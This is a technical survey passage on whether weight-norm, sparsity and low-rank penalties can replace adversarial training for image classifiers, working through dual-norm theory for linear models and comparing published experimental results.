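# Weight-norm and sparsity penalties as substitutes for adversarial training

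## Adversarial training and the penalties proposed to replace it

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label. Nearly all current image classifiers are neural networks, which are stacks of weight matrices with a simple nonlinear function between each matrix and the next. Someone who can inspect such a network can usually make it mislabel a picture it had labeled correctly, using changes too slight for a human to notice. Adversarial training, the standard remedy, replaces each training example with the most damaging altered version that an attack can find. This works to a useful degree, but running the attack repeatedly multiplies the computation needed for training. A weight penalty usually takes less computation because it is a term in the training loss that depends only on the weights and needs no attack. Researchers have suggested such penalties since 2013,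 and in 2019 a group at RWTH Aachen University asked whether penalties that make the weights sparse and low-rank could produce robustness without adversarial training.

### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) gave the first account of adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. Given an image x, they searched for the shortest perturbation r, in Euclidean length, for which the network gave x + r a chosen wrong label. For every network and image they tried, they found one that was hard to see. Random noise does far less harm even when it is much larger, so the direction of the change matters much more than its size. On MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, adversarial perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 per pixel reduced a small network's accuracy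 to zero. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits barely readable, yet the classifier still got about half of them right.

"Slightly" still needs a number. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give the usual definition. Take an input x that the classifier labels correctly, a way of measuring distance, and a limit ε. An adversarial example is any valid input within distance ε of x that gets a different label. The limit ε is the perturbation budget, and it means nothing until one says which norm measures the distance. Two norms dominate the literature:

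- The l∞ norm of a perturbation is the largest change to any single pixel. Under an l∞ budget the attacker may change every pixel at once, each by up to ε.
- The l2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Here the attacker has to trade a large change in a few pixels against a small change in many.

If all n pixel values change by ε, the perturbation has l2 length ε√n, so a fixed l∞ budget permits perturbations of greater l2 length as images grow. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues, 2025) uses the customary budgets of 8/255 in l∞ and 0.5 in l2 for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs with 3,072 values each. The l∞ budget permits perturbations with an l2 length of up to about 1.74, more than three times the l2 budget.

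Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, justified the l∞ norm by the way cameras and files store pictures. An 8-bit image discards everything below 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier has no good reason to respond to smaller changes. They changed the label that GoogLeNet, a network trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs, gave one photograph by shifting every pixel value by .007, which corresponds to the smallest bit of the 8-bit encoding.

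### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss L(θ, x, y) small over examples x with labels y. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the adversarial version as a minimisation with a maximisation inside it:

minimise over θ:  E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In the inner problem, the attacker looks for the perturbation δ within the budget that raises the loss most. The trainer then adjusts the weights to reduce that loss, which is the outer problem. In practice, this means running an attack on each image in a small batch, then taking an ordinary gradient step on the weights using the perturbed images. Danskin's theorem supports this procedure when the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that neither condition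 holds for these networks, and they rely instead on experiments in which the adversarial loss fell steadily.

On CIFAR-10, with an l∞ budget of 8/255, adversarial training raised their larger network's accuracy under a 20-step attack from 3.5% to 45.8%, but lowered its accuracy on clean images from 95.2% to 87.3%. It took more computation than standard training because it ran seven attack steps for every image, each with its own gradient computation. Later methods have improved on these figures, but in 2025 Barsbey and colleagues still described adversarial training as the primary way to obtain robust models.

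Four attacks recur in the experiments on weight penalties.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, then takes a single step, moving each pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss: x + ε·sign(∇ₓL).

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of the same kind and, after each one, moves the image back inside the budget if it has left it. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on FGSM examples. It correctly classified 90.9% of test images perturbed by FGSM but 0.0% of those perturbed by PGD, so a robustness figure depends heavily on the attack used to measure it.

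DeepFool (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) searches for the smallest perturbation that changes an image's label, without a fixed budget. It approximates the network near the image by a linear function, moves the image to the nearest point on the resulting flat decision boundary, and repeats until the label changes. In one of the paper's illustrations, the label changes from "whale" to "turtle". The method gives each image a distance to the decision boundary, but it is greedy and may miss the true minimum.

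Croce and Hein's AutoAttack combines four attacks: two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, the gradient-based attack FAB, and Square Attack, which uses only the network's outputs. Including an attack that doesn't use gradients is a useful check because some networks look robust only through gradient masking, which makes their gradients useless for finding adversarial inputs. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models, and for 13 of them robust accuracy was more than 10% lower than in earlier evaluations. AutoAttack has since become the common way to compare defences. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes the public leaderboard RobustBench, which ranked over 120 defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack.

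### Four penalties on the weights

The alternative objective has no inner maximisation:

minimise over θ:  E [ L(θ, x, y) ] + λ·R(W₁, …, Wₘ)

Here W₁ to Wₘ are the weight matrices of the m layers, with W₁ applied to the image first. R is the penalty, and λ sets how much it counts relative to the ordinary loss. The formula does not include the budget ε, so the trainer has to find a suitable λ by trial or derive it from theory. Langenberg, Balda and colleagues (2019) tried the first three penalties below in *On the Effect of Low-Rank Weights on Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks*. The product of the norms comes from separate work.

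The **layerwise l1 penalty** is R = Σᵢ ‖Wᵢ‖₁, where ‖W‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of W's entries. The slope of |w| stays the same however small w becomes, so the penalty keeps pushing a small weight until it reaches zero. The slope of a squared penalty shrinks with the weight, so many small weights remain. Each layer can have its own λ.

The **layerwise nuclear norm** penalty is R = Σᵢ ‖Wᵢ‖∗, where the nuclear norm ‖Wᵢ‖∗ is the sum of the singular values of Wᵢ. A matrix maps the unit sphere onto an ellipsoid, and its singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … are the lengths of the ellipsoid's half-axes. The spectral norm is the largest singular value, σ₁, and the Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values. The rank is the number of non-zero singular values, which is the number of independent directions in the matrix's output. Penalising the nuclear norm pushes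 singular values towards zero, as the l1 penalty does to individual weights, and so lowers the rank. Low rank is distinct from sparsity, since an identity matrix is very sparse but has full rank, while a matrix filled with ones has rank one but no zeros.

The **norm of the product**, R = ‖Wₘ⋯W₂W₁‖₁, is the l1 norm of the single matrix obtained by multiplying all the weight matrices together. Langenberg and colleagues call this the joint penalty. (They print the factors in the opposite order, but their definition of the network puts W₁ next to the input.) They motivate the penalty with linear networks, which have no nonlinear functions between the layers, so the product is exactly the map that the network computes. For other networks, they claim only that the penalty might help if a linear model is an adequate approximation.

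The **product of the norms** penalty, R = ‖Wₘ‖ × … × ‖W₁‖, multiplies the operator norms of the layers' weight matrices. A matrix's operator norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. For l2 this is the spectral norm. For l∞ it is the largest l1 norm of any row, as *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (2018) sets out. The usual nonlinear function, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero and cannot push two vectors further apart, so the network's output can change by at most R times the change in its input. R is therefore an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant.

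Szegedy and colleagues proposed penalising the bound of each layer in the same paper that first described adversarial examples. They cautioned that a small bound rules out adversarial examples, but a large one does not prove that any exist. The bound can easily be large because a network's Lipschitz constant can grow exponentially with its depth, as *Parseval Networks* (2017) points out.

The norm of a product of weight matrices can be much smaller than the product of their norms. Suppose W₁ stretches the first coordinate by 10 and shrinks the second to a tenth, while W₂ does the reverse. Their product is the identity matrix, with spectral norm 1, but each layer has spectral norm 10, so the product of the norms is 100. In general, ‖W₂W₁‖ ≤ ‖W₂‖·‖W₁‖, with equality only if W₁ maps a direction it stretches most onto a direction W₂ stretches most. With a ReLU between the layers, the product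 of the norms is still a valid bound, though it may be loose, whereas the norm of the product describes a linear map that the network no longer computes.

### Measuring structure and robustness

Trained weights are rarely exactly zero, so counting zeros or computing the exact rank gives little information. Langenberg and colleagues use two ratios instead:

effective sparsity = ‖W‖₁ / ‖W‖_F  effective rank = ‖W‖∗ / ‖W‖_F

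where ‖W‖_F is the Frobenius norm. The name "effective sparsity" misleads a little, because lower values mean sparser weights. A matrix with s non-zero entries of equal size has effective sparsity √s. The effective rank of a matrix with r equal non-zero singular values is √r, so for a first layer of 20 × 784 weights, the size in their MNIST network, it lies between 1 and about 4.5.

Neither ratio depends on the scale of the weights. Halving every weight halves the l1 norm and the nuclear norm but leaves both ratios unchanged. An l1 or nuclear-norm penalty can therefore fall because the weights have become sparser, lower in rank, or simply smaller. Smaller weights reduce the network's response to any perturbation, so a gain in robustness under either penalty does not by itself show that sparsity or low rank produced it.

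For robustness itself there are also two measures. Robust accuracy is the share of all test examples that the network still classifies correctly under attack at a stated budget. The fooling ratio, which Langenberg and colleagues report, is the share of the correctly classified examples whose label the attack changes. If the attacker leaves alone the images that the network already gets wrong, then

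robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − fooling ratio)

A network with 95% clean accuracy and a fooling ratio of 40% has a robust accuracy of 57%. The fooling ratio alone can make a bad classifier look good. A classifier that gives every image the same label has a fooling ratio of zero, but its robust accuracy is 10% on ten equally common classes. This matters for strong penalties, which can reduce clean accuracy.

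### The question of 2019

Interest in sparse and low-rank weights began when Mądry and colleagues found that the first layer of their adversarially trained MNIST network used only 3 of its 32 filters, each with a single non-zero weight. Such a filter rescales the image, and together with its bias and the ReLU it acts as a threshold, so pixels well below the threshold give zero output even if an attacker changes them slightly. Guo and colleagues (2018) then studied the link between sparsity and robustness directly in *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness*. According to Langenberg and colleagues, they found that sparser networks were more robust up to a limit, beyond which robustness declined.

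Langenberg and colleagues studied rank as well as sparsity. They took networks they had trained in the ordinary way, continued with adversarial training at an l∞ budget of 0.05, and saw effective sparsity and effective rank fall in some layers, most visibly in the first layer of the MNIST network. From this they concluded that adversarial training leads to low-rank and sparse weights. They then asked whether one could "improve the adversarial robustness by promoting sparsity and low-rankness without adversarial training". They claim that one can, because the penalties substantially lowered the fooling ratio in their experiments, though they concede that the result did not match adversarial training.

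Even if adversarial training produces sparse weights, that does not imply that imposing sparsity will make a network robust. The sparsity may be a by-product of whatever makes the network robust, in which case a penalty could reproduce the sparsity without the robustness. For example, a threshold filter with one non-zero weight protects against small changes only if its bias puts the threshold in the right place, and a penalty on the weights does not help to do that.

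Mądry and colleagues had built the features of their robust network into other models by hand, without adversarial training, and a simple PGD attack fooled those models on every test image. This result casts doubt on replacing adversarial training with a penalty but does not rule it out, because a penalty acts throughout training and lets the remaining weights adapt, which hand-copied features may not. In a more controlled test, Barsbey and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer on MNIST under a nuclear-norm penalty. They reset the Frobenius norm of its first weight matrix at every step, so that the penalty could change the matrix's structure but not its overall size. As they strengthened the penalty, accuracy under attack fell.

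## Weight penalties and adversarial training in a linear classifier

For a linear classifier, the attacker's best perturbation has an exact formula. Substituting this formula into the adversarial training objective replaces the inner maximisation with a norm of the weights, so training doesn't require running an attack. Adversarial training then differs from a weight penalty only in which norm it uses and whether that norm is inside the loss or added to it.

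The classifier has a weight vector w, with one weight per input feature, and a bias b. For an input x, it computes the score w·x + b and predicts +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. If the true label is y, the margin y(w·x + b) is positive when the prediction is right and grows as the score moves further to the correct side of zero.

### The worst perturbation and the dual norm

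If an attacker adds δ to the input, the margin changes by y(w·δ). Under an l∞ budget of ε, the attacker does the most damage by moving every feature the full distance ε in the direction that lowers the margin, so δⱼ = −ε·y·sign(wⱼ). This reduces the margin by ε|wⱼ| for each feature j, and by ε‖w‖₁ in total. Under an l2 budget of ε, the most damaging perturbation points in the direction of −yw and reduces the margin by ε‖w‖₂.

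Both are cases of one rule. The dual norm ‖w‖∗ is the largest value that w·δ can reach when δ has length at most 1 in the attacker's norm. (For a vector the star stands for the dual norm; for a matrix it stood for the nuclear norm.) Scaling δ up to length ε gives

worst-case margin = y(w·x + b) − ε‖w‖∗

The l1 and l∞ norms are dual to each other, and the l2 norm is dual to itself. FGSM finds the exact worst-case l∞ perturbation for a linear classifier, but only an approximation for a deep network. The loss of margin is the same for every input because the gradient of the score is w everywhere.

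Goodfellow and colleagues used this calculation to explain why even a linear classifier has adversarial examples. If the n weights have average magnitude m, an l∞ attack shifts the score by εmn. For a fixed ε, the shift grows with the number of pixels. On a 784-pixel MNIST digit with ε = 0.25, the shift is 196 times the average weight magnitude.

### The norm inside the loss and outside it

Logistic regression, the usual way to train such a classifier, minimises the average of ℓ(m) = log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is the margin. Since ℓ falls as the margin rises, the perturbation that lowers the margin most also raises the loss most. Under an l∞ attack the two objectives are therefore

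adversarial training: minimise E [ ℓ( y(w·x + b) − ε‖w‖₁ ) ]

l1 penalty: minimise E [ ℓ( y(w·x + b) ) ] + λ‖w‖₁

*Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) proves that the same substitution holds for any attack norm and any convex loss, under a mild continuity condition.

Adversarial training puts the norm inside the loss, so the effect of increasing ‖w‖₁ depends on the margin. The slope of ℓ at margin m is −1/(1 + eᵐ), so for an example with worst-case margin m, a small increase in ‖w‖₁ raises the loss by ε/(1 + eᵐ) per unit. With ε = 0.25, this rate is 0.248 at a margin of −5, 0.125 at zero, and 0.0017 at a margin of 5. In the penalised objective, the penalty rises by λ per unit regardless of the margins.

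Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2014 that an l1 penalty is more pessimistic than adversarial training because it keeps shrinking the weights even when every margin is wide. In adversarial training, the weight-norm term inside the loss fades once the classifier is confident enough on the perturbed examples. They added that this fading is not guaranteed, since a model that cannot fit the data never reaches wide margins, and adversarial training then only makes the fit worse.

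With more than two classes, the penalty overstates the danger further. It counts each class's weight vector as if the attacker could perturb each class score separately, but a single perturbation usually cannot align with all of those vectors at once. The coefficient therefore has to be much smaller than ε. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained nonlinear maxout networks on MNIST, adversarial training worked well at ε = 0.25, but an l1 penalty of 0.0025 on the first layer was too strong and left over 5% error on the training set. Weaker penalties brought no benefit.

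Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, disputed this account. ("Weight decay" is the common name for a penalty on the size of the weights.) They start from the fact that multiplying w and b by the same positive number leaves every prediction unchanged, so the size of w matters only through the loss. Let d(x) be the signed Euclidean distance from x to the decision boundary. The score equals ‖w‖₂·d(x), and in the l2 case the two objectives become

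l2 penalty: minimise E [ ℓ( ‖w‖₂ · y·d(x) ) ] + λ‖w‖₂

l2 adversarial training: minimise E [ ℓ( ‖w‖₂ · (y·d(x) − ε) ) ]

The penalty controls the factor ‖w‖₂, which rescales the loss. When the weights are large, only examples near the boundary or on its wrong side contribute much, but as the weights shrink, ℓ becomes almost linear over the whole dataset and every example counts about equally. Adversarial training instead moves each example a distance ε towards the wrong side of the boundary.

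Galloway and colleagues prefer rescaling because it remains stable at any strength, whereas a large enough translation puts all the data on the wrong side of the decision boundary. In their l∞ experiments with ε = 0.25, most of the training occurred where the loss is nearly linear. In that region, the norm inside the loss acts like a penalty added outside it with λ = ε, and they did not see its effect disappear.

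They also warn that, for large ε, adversarial training may teach the classifier to prefer wrong labels. This cannot happen at the minimum of the adversarial loss. Setting w and b to zero gives every example a loss of log 2. Because ℓ is convex, any weights that do at least as well must have an average worst-case margin of zero or more, so their average margin on clean inputs is at least ε‖w‖₁. Too large an ε therefore makes the classifier useless, but does not make it prefer wrong labels. Faghri, Gowal and colleagues (2021) note in *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* that as ε grows without limit, the solution predicts the more frequent label.

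### Separable data and the most robust separator

The disagreement about fading matters less when some linear classifier gets every training example right, in which case the data are called linearly separable. This is common when there are more features than examples. The worst-case margins are all positive as long as ε stays below

tolerance = (smallest margin in the training set) / ‖w‖∗

Multiplying w and b by a constant scales the numerator and denominator by the same factor, so we can fix the smallest margin at 1. The most robust separator is then the one with the smallest dual norm. For separable data, the maximally robust classifier is thus the same as the maximum-margin classifier (with the margin divided by the dual norm) and the minimum-norm classifier, an equivalence Faghri and colleagues take from the robust optimisation literature.

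A weight penalty can find the linear classifier most robust to an l∞ attack without requiring a value of ε. Rosset, Zhu and Hastie (2004) proved in *Boosting as a Regularized Path to a Maximum Margin Classifier* that, for logistic and exponential loss on separable data, the solution under a limit on the l1 norm of the weights converges to an "l1-optimal" separating hyperplane as the limit is relaxed. Relaxing the limit amounts to shrinking the penalty coefficient λ towards zero. The weights then grow and the margins widen. For wide margins, the loss ℓ(m) is close to e⁻ᵐ, so the example with the smallest margin dominates the total loss. Among weight vectors with the same l1 norm, the best one therefore has the largest smallest margin, which also makes it the most robust to an l∞ attack.

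Adversarial training at a fixed ε may not find this classifier, even if ε is set to the largest tolerable budget. As Faghri and colleagues point out, adversarial training minimises an average loss. That average can be lower for a classifier that gets one perturbed example wrong and the rest right with great confidence than for one that gets every perturbed example right with little confidence.

All of this concerns only the training examples. The tolerance measures how far an attacker must move those points, and a test example may lie closer to the boundary than any of them.

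### Matching the penalty to the attack

A small example shows how much the choice of norm matters. Suppose each input has 101 features. The first has size 1, the other 100 have size 0.05, and all have the same sign as the label. Any classifier with positive weights and no bias labels these inputs correctly, so the choice among such classifiers depends only on the penalty.

A unit of weight on the first feature adds 1 to the margin, while a unit on a small feature adds 0.05. Using the first feature alone therefore gives the smallest l1 norm for a given margin. With w = (1, 0, …, 0), the margin and the l1 norm are both 1, so the classifier tolerates any l∞ change smaller than 1.

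The smallest l2 norm comes from weights proportional to the features, w = (1, 0.05, …, 0.05). The margin is now 1 + 100 × 0.0025 = 1.25, but the l1 norm is 1 + 100 × 0.05 = 6, so the classifier tolerates an l∞ change of only 1.25/6, or about 0.21. An attacker who can make a larger change can reverse all the small features at once, and their combined effect outweighs that of the first feature.

Penalising the l∞ norm, which is the size of the largest weight, makes all the weights equal. This gives the following tolerances.

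| Norm penalised | Resulting weights | Tolerated l∞ change | Tolerated l2 change | Tolerated l1 change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | first feature only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| l2 | proportional to feature size | 0.21 | 1.12 | 1.25 |
| l∞ | all equal | 0.06 | 0.60 | 6 |

In each column, the penalty dual to the attack gives the best result. Here, using the l1 penalty against an l2 attack reduces tolerance by about a tenth from the best attainable, while using the l2 penalty against an l∞ attack reduces it by almost four fifths.

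Even without a penalty, the choice of optimiser can determine which attacks a linear classifier resists best. Faghri and colleagues show this by combining the minimum-norm equivalence with an earlier theorem about training with exponential loss on separable data, using suitably small steps. Coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the steepest gradient, converges to the separator most robust to l∞ attacks. Ordinary gradient descent converges to the one most robust to l2 attacks, and sign gradient descent, which changes every weight by the same amount, converges to the one most robust to l1 attacks. In the example, these methods produce the three rows of the table in order. Ordinary training of a linear classifier therefore has the same effect as a vanishing l2 penalty, which is poorly suited to l∞ attacks. The result for gradient descent extends to fully connected networks with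 several linear layers.

### What gradient descent finds under adversarial training

If the budget is smaller than the greatest tolerance, the adversarial loss has no minimum at finite weights. It approaches zero as the weights grow in any of many directions, and the optimiser determines which one they follow. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, identify this direction for gradient descent on l∞-adversarial logistic regression without a bias. It is the vector w of l2 length 1 that makes the smallest worst-case margin as large as possible. The attack lowers each margin by ε times the l1 norm of w, but the length constraint that comes from gradient descent uses the l2 norm, so the direction is a compromise between the two norms that depends on ε.

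In the example with 101 features, this direction gives each feature a weight proportional to its size minus ε, or zero if the feature is smaller than ε. Training with a budget of 0.02 gives the large feature and each small feature weights in the ratio 0.98 to 0.03, and the classifier tolerates an l∞ change of about 0.28. With any budget from 0.05 up to 1, the small features get zero weight, and adversarial training produces the same classifier as the vanishing l1 penalty. Below 0.05 the penalty does better, even though adversarial training targets the right attack.

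Earlier work proved the same limit only for step sizes exponentially small in the input dimension. Feng and Paudice prove it for every constant step size, and show that the error in the direction shrinks like ln ln t / ln t after t steps. They also give a dataset on which the error shrinks no faster. That ratio is about 0.19 after a million steps and 0.15 after a billion, so a real training run may end far from the limit.

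The adversarial loss can fall just as slowly. For any budget below 2 and any sufficiently long run, Feng and Paudice construct a dataset on which the adversarial loss is still above a fixed constant at the end of the run, whatever the constant step size. If training continues indefinitely, the loss rises again infinitely often. The dataset is a single example with one feature of size 2 and a vast number of tiny features, each smaller than the budget. The l1 norm has a kink at zero, so the weights on the tiny features jump back and forth across zero, and with large steps they increase the loss by more than the large feature reduces it. An l1 penalty outside the loss has the same kink. The construction is a worst case and its dimension grows with the length of the run, so it does not predict what happens on a given real dataset.

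### Linear regression

When the model predicts a number instead of a class, the relation between attack and penalty is more exact. The attacker can push the prediction away from the target y by ε‖w‖∗, whichever side it started on. Ribeiro and colleagues write the worst-case squared error of a linear model as

( |y − w·x| + ε‖w‖∗ )² = (y − w·x)² + 2ε|y − w·x|·‖w‖∗ + ε²‖w‖∗²

The middle term shrinks with the error on the clean input, but the last term does not, so the penalty on the norm never disappears, although it can in classification.

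When there are more features than examples and no example is a linear combination of the others, many weight vectors fit the training data exactly. The minimum-norm interpolator is the one with the smallest dual norm. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that this interpolator minimises the adversarial error if and only if ε is at or below a threshold they compute from the data. Ridge regression, which penalises the squared l2 norm, reaches the minimum-l2 interpolator only in the limit as λ goes to zero. The Lasso, which penalises the l1 norm, reaches the minimum-l1 interpolator only in the same limit.

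A single example with y = 1 and an input x of l2 length 1 shows how adversarial training differs from ridge regression. The best weights have the form w = a·x for some number a. Under an l2 attack, the worst-case error is |1 − a| + ε|a|. This is smallest at a = 1, an exact fit, when ε is below 1, and at a = 0 when ε is above 1, so the solution jumps from 1 to 0 as ε rises past 1. Ridge regression minimises (1 − a)² + λa² and gives a = 1/(1 + λ), which approaches 1 smoothly as λ shrinks but never reaches it for positive λ. Ribeiro and colleagues observed the same jump on synthetic data with 60 examples and 200 features, at the threshold their theorem gives.

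Outside this regime, l∞-adversarial training and the Lasso can produce very similar weights. On a dataset of 442 diabetes patients with ten variables each, the two methods passed through nearly identical sets of weights as ε and λ varied. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that they coincide, for some λ, when the outputs are positive, the inputs have mean zero and the weights are small enough. But there is no closed formula for converting ε into λ, so the trainer would still have to search for the right λ.

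The standard guarantee for the Lasso requires a λ proportional to the noise in the outputs, which is usually unknown. Adversarial training has a practical advantage here, because the corresponding guarantee for l∞-adversarial training holds for a budget that does not depend on the scale of the noise. The norms still need to match, since for the minimum-l2 interpolator under an l∞ attack, the bound on the additional error grows with the square root of the number of features.

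Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, studies the course of training for least squares under an l2 attack with Gaussian inputs. The model trains by stochastic gradient descent and sees each example once. Up to constant factors that do not depend on the dimension, the adversarial error evolves like that of ordinary least squares with a learning rate and an l2 penalty that both change during training, depending on the ratio of the norm of the weights to the typical size of the error. If this ratio settles, the final weights solve a ridge regression problem. The expansion of the squared error above suggests why. With Gaussian errors, the middle term adds a penalty that is strong when the errors are large relative to the weights and weakens as the errors shrink. A fixed ridge penalty can therefore reproduce the end point of adversarial training, but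 only if the trainer already knows the strength at which the changing penalty will settle.

### Sparsity in a linear classifier

These results concern the norm of the weights, while the proposal of 2019 concerned sparsity. In *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness*, Guo and colleagues connect the two with a theorem about binary linear classifiers without a bias. They define r∞ as the accuracy under FGSM with budget ε, and r₂ as the average Euclidean distance from an example to the decision boundary, counting misclassified examples as zero. The two classes are equally common, and the classifier has the same accuracy t on both. Let μ₊ and μ₋ be the average correctly classified inputs of the two classes. Then

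r₂ = (t/2) · w·(μ₊ − μ₋) / ‖w‖₂

r∞ ≤ (t/2) · w·(μ₊ − μ₋) / (ε‖w‖₁)

Averaging the distance |w·x|/‖w‖₂ over the correctly classified examples gives the equality for r₂. With the means held fixed, r₂ is largest when w points along μ₊ − μ₋, and the formula does not favour zero weights. For r∞, an example remains correctly classified under the attack only if its margin exceeds ε‖w‖₁. The bound then follows from Markov's inequality, by which a non-negative quantity exceeds a given value with probability at most its mean divided by that value.

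Because the second line is only an upper bound, a small l1 norm allows high robust accuracy but doesn't guarantee it. In the 101-feature example with ε = 0.5, the bound for the l2 choice of weights is 0.42, but the true robust accuracy of those weights is zero. For the l1 choice, the bound is 2, which is uninformative because robust accuracy cannot exceed 1. For several classes, Guo and colleagues obtain similar upper bounds for both measures under two additional assumptions about the attack. These bounds use the norm of the difference between each class's weights and the average over the classes.

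A more direct link comes from the tolerance of a single example. Its distance to the boundary is its margin divided by ‖w‖₂ under an l2 attack, and its margin divided by ‖w‖₁ under an l∞ attack. Dividing the first by the second gives ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂, which is the effective sparsity of w, so

l∞ distance = l2 distance / effective sparsity

If pruning makes the weights sparser without bringing the examples closer to the boundary in l2, robustness to l∞ attacks must improve.

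Guo and colleagues' experiments fit this well. They trained ten linear classifiers to separate the digits 1 and 7 in MNIST, with an average accuracy of 99.17%, and ten more to classify all ten digits, with an average accuracy of 92.26%. They then repeatedly set the smallest third of the remaining weights to zero and retrained the rest, until they had removed over 99% of the weights. In both tasks, accuracy under an l∞ attack with ε = 0.1 tended to rise with sparsity until clean accuracy began to fall. The average l2 distance, as measured by DeepFool, stayed about the same or fell slightly. In the two-digit task, the first round of pruning lowered it from 2.0103 to 2.0009.

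This is good evidence about sparsity in particular. Rescaling a linear classifier's weights does not change its robustness, so smaller weights cannot explain the gain. But Guo and colleagues created the sparsity by pruning, and an l1 penalty may produce the same number of zeros but leave different weights nonzero.

### Telling threes from sevens

Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression model to tell the MNIST digits 3 and 7 apart. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean test images and 99% under FGSM with ε = 0.25. They reported no weight penalty for this model, and Galloway and colleagues returned to it four years later to test one.

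One of their models started from the difference between the average 3 and the average 7, which they call expert initialisation, and then trained with an l2 penalty of λ = 0.05. They found that training from scratch with an l2 penalty leads to roughly the same weights. The rescaling argument predicts this because, when the weights are small, the loss is nearly a straight line, and the best direction under an l2 penalty is the difference between the class means. Guo and colleagues' formula favours the same direction for l2 robustness.

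| Training | Clean error | Error under FGSM, ε = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 1.6% | 99% |
| l2 penalty, λ = 0.05, expert initialisation | 4% | 59% |
| l2 penalty, λ = 3.25 | about 4% | 64% |
| l1 penalty, λ = 3.25 | about 4% | 43% |
| Adversarial training with FGSM, ε = 0.25 | about 4% | about 29% |

At about the same clean error, adversarial training protected best against an l∞ attack, followed by the l1 penalty and then the l2 penalty. This order agrees with the dual-norm argument. However, an l1 penalty of λ = 32 reduced the error under attack to 25%, slightly below that of adversarial training. FGSM is the strongest possible l∞ attack on a linear classifier, so these results cannot be due to gradient masking.

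The λ values are hard to interpret. With pixel values between 0 and 1 and a loss averaged over examples, the l1-penalized loss has its minimum at w = 0 for any λ above 0.5. Either the experiments weighted the two terms differently from the published formula, or training stopped before reaching the minimum. In either case, the λ of 32 is not comparable with the ε of 0.25.

Galloway and colleagues did not regard the 25% as a success, because a classifier's score against one attack is little evidence of how it responds to others. They tested this with an l0 attack, which limits how many pixels the attacker may change but not by how much. They found the pixels with the largest positive and negative weights in the l∞-tuned models and set them to 1. Changing about 20 of the 784 pixels was enough to reduce the FGSM-trained model's accuracy to chance or below. The undefended model, which FGSM had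 defeated almost completely, withstood this attack well.

The dual norm explains the reversal. Changing k pixels by at most 1 each gives a perturbation with l1 norm at most k, and the norm dual to l1 is the size of the largest weight. Both l∞-adversarial training and an l1 penalty concentrate the weights on a few pixels. This keeps the sum of the weights' sizes small relative to the margin but increases the influence of the largest weights.

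Galloway and colleagues call weight decay the sounder method because the model with expert initialisation and an l2 penalty was reasonably robust to both attacks. Under the l∞ attack, however, it made about twice as many errors as the adversarially trained model. The comparison also favours the penalty somewhat, because the adversarial training used only l∞ perturbations and not the other attack, which defeated the adversarially trained model.

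## Weight penalties in deep linear networks

A deep linear network is equivalent to a single matrix, but the effect that a penalty on its layers has on that matrix depends on the number of layers and on which inputs each layer connects. The same penalty can therefore protect against different attacks in different architectures.

### The product matrix and the joint penalty

A network with m layers turns an input x into the scores Ax, where A = Wₘ⋯W₂W₁. The matrix A has one row aₖ for each class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score aₖ·x. To change the label from y to k, an attacker has to wipe out the lead (a_y − aₖ)·x. The dual-norm argument for a linear classifier applies to this difference of rows, so the smallest l∞ change that alters a correct label is

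l∞ tolerance at x = min over k ≠ y of (a_y − aₖ)·x / ‖a_y − aₖ‖₁

This is exact at any depth. The joint penalty ‖A‖₁ satisfies

‖a_y − aₖ‖₁ ≤ ‖a_y‖₁ + ‖aₖ‖₁ ≤ ‖A‖₁

so a small joint penalty limits what the attacker can do to every pair of classes at once. Langenberg and colleagues include the penalty for this reason.

The bound is loose when there are many classes. If ten rows each have l1 norm 1 and no two of them use the same pixel, the difference between any two rows has l1 norm 2, while ‖A‖₁ is 10. The bound can also be loose because adding the same vector to all ten rows changes ‖A‖₁ but not the predictions or the differences between rows. This second kind of looseness does little harm in training, because the loss does not depend on the shared vector and minimizing the penalty removes as much of it as possible.

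The joint penalty acts on A directly, whereas a layerwise l1 penalty acts on the factors. *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness* suggests that sparser factors make a sparse product more likely, but this tendency has large exceptions. The 1,024 × 1,024 Hadamard matrix, whose entries are all 1 or −1, is a product of ten matrices with only two non-zero entries in each row, so about 20,000 non-zero weights produce over a million non-zero entries. Conversely, a dense orthogonal matrix multiplied by its transpose gives the identity, which is as sparse as an invertible matrix can be.

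### The norm of the product and the product of the norms

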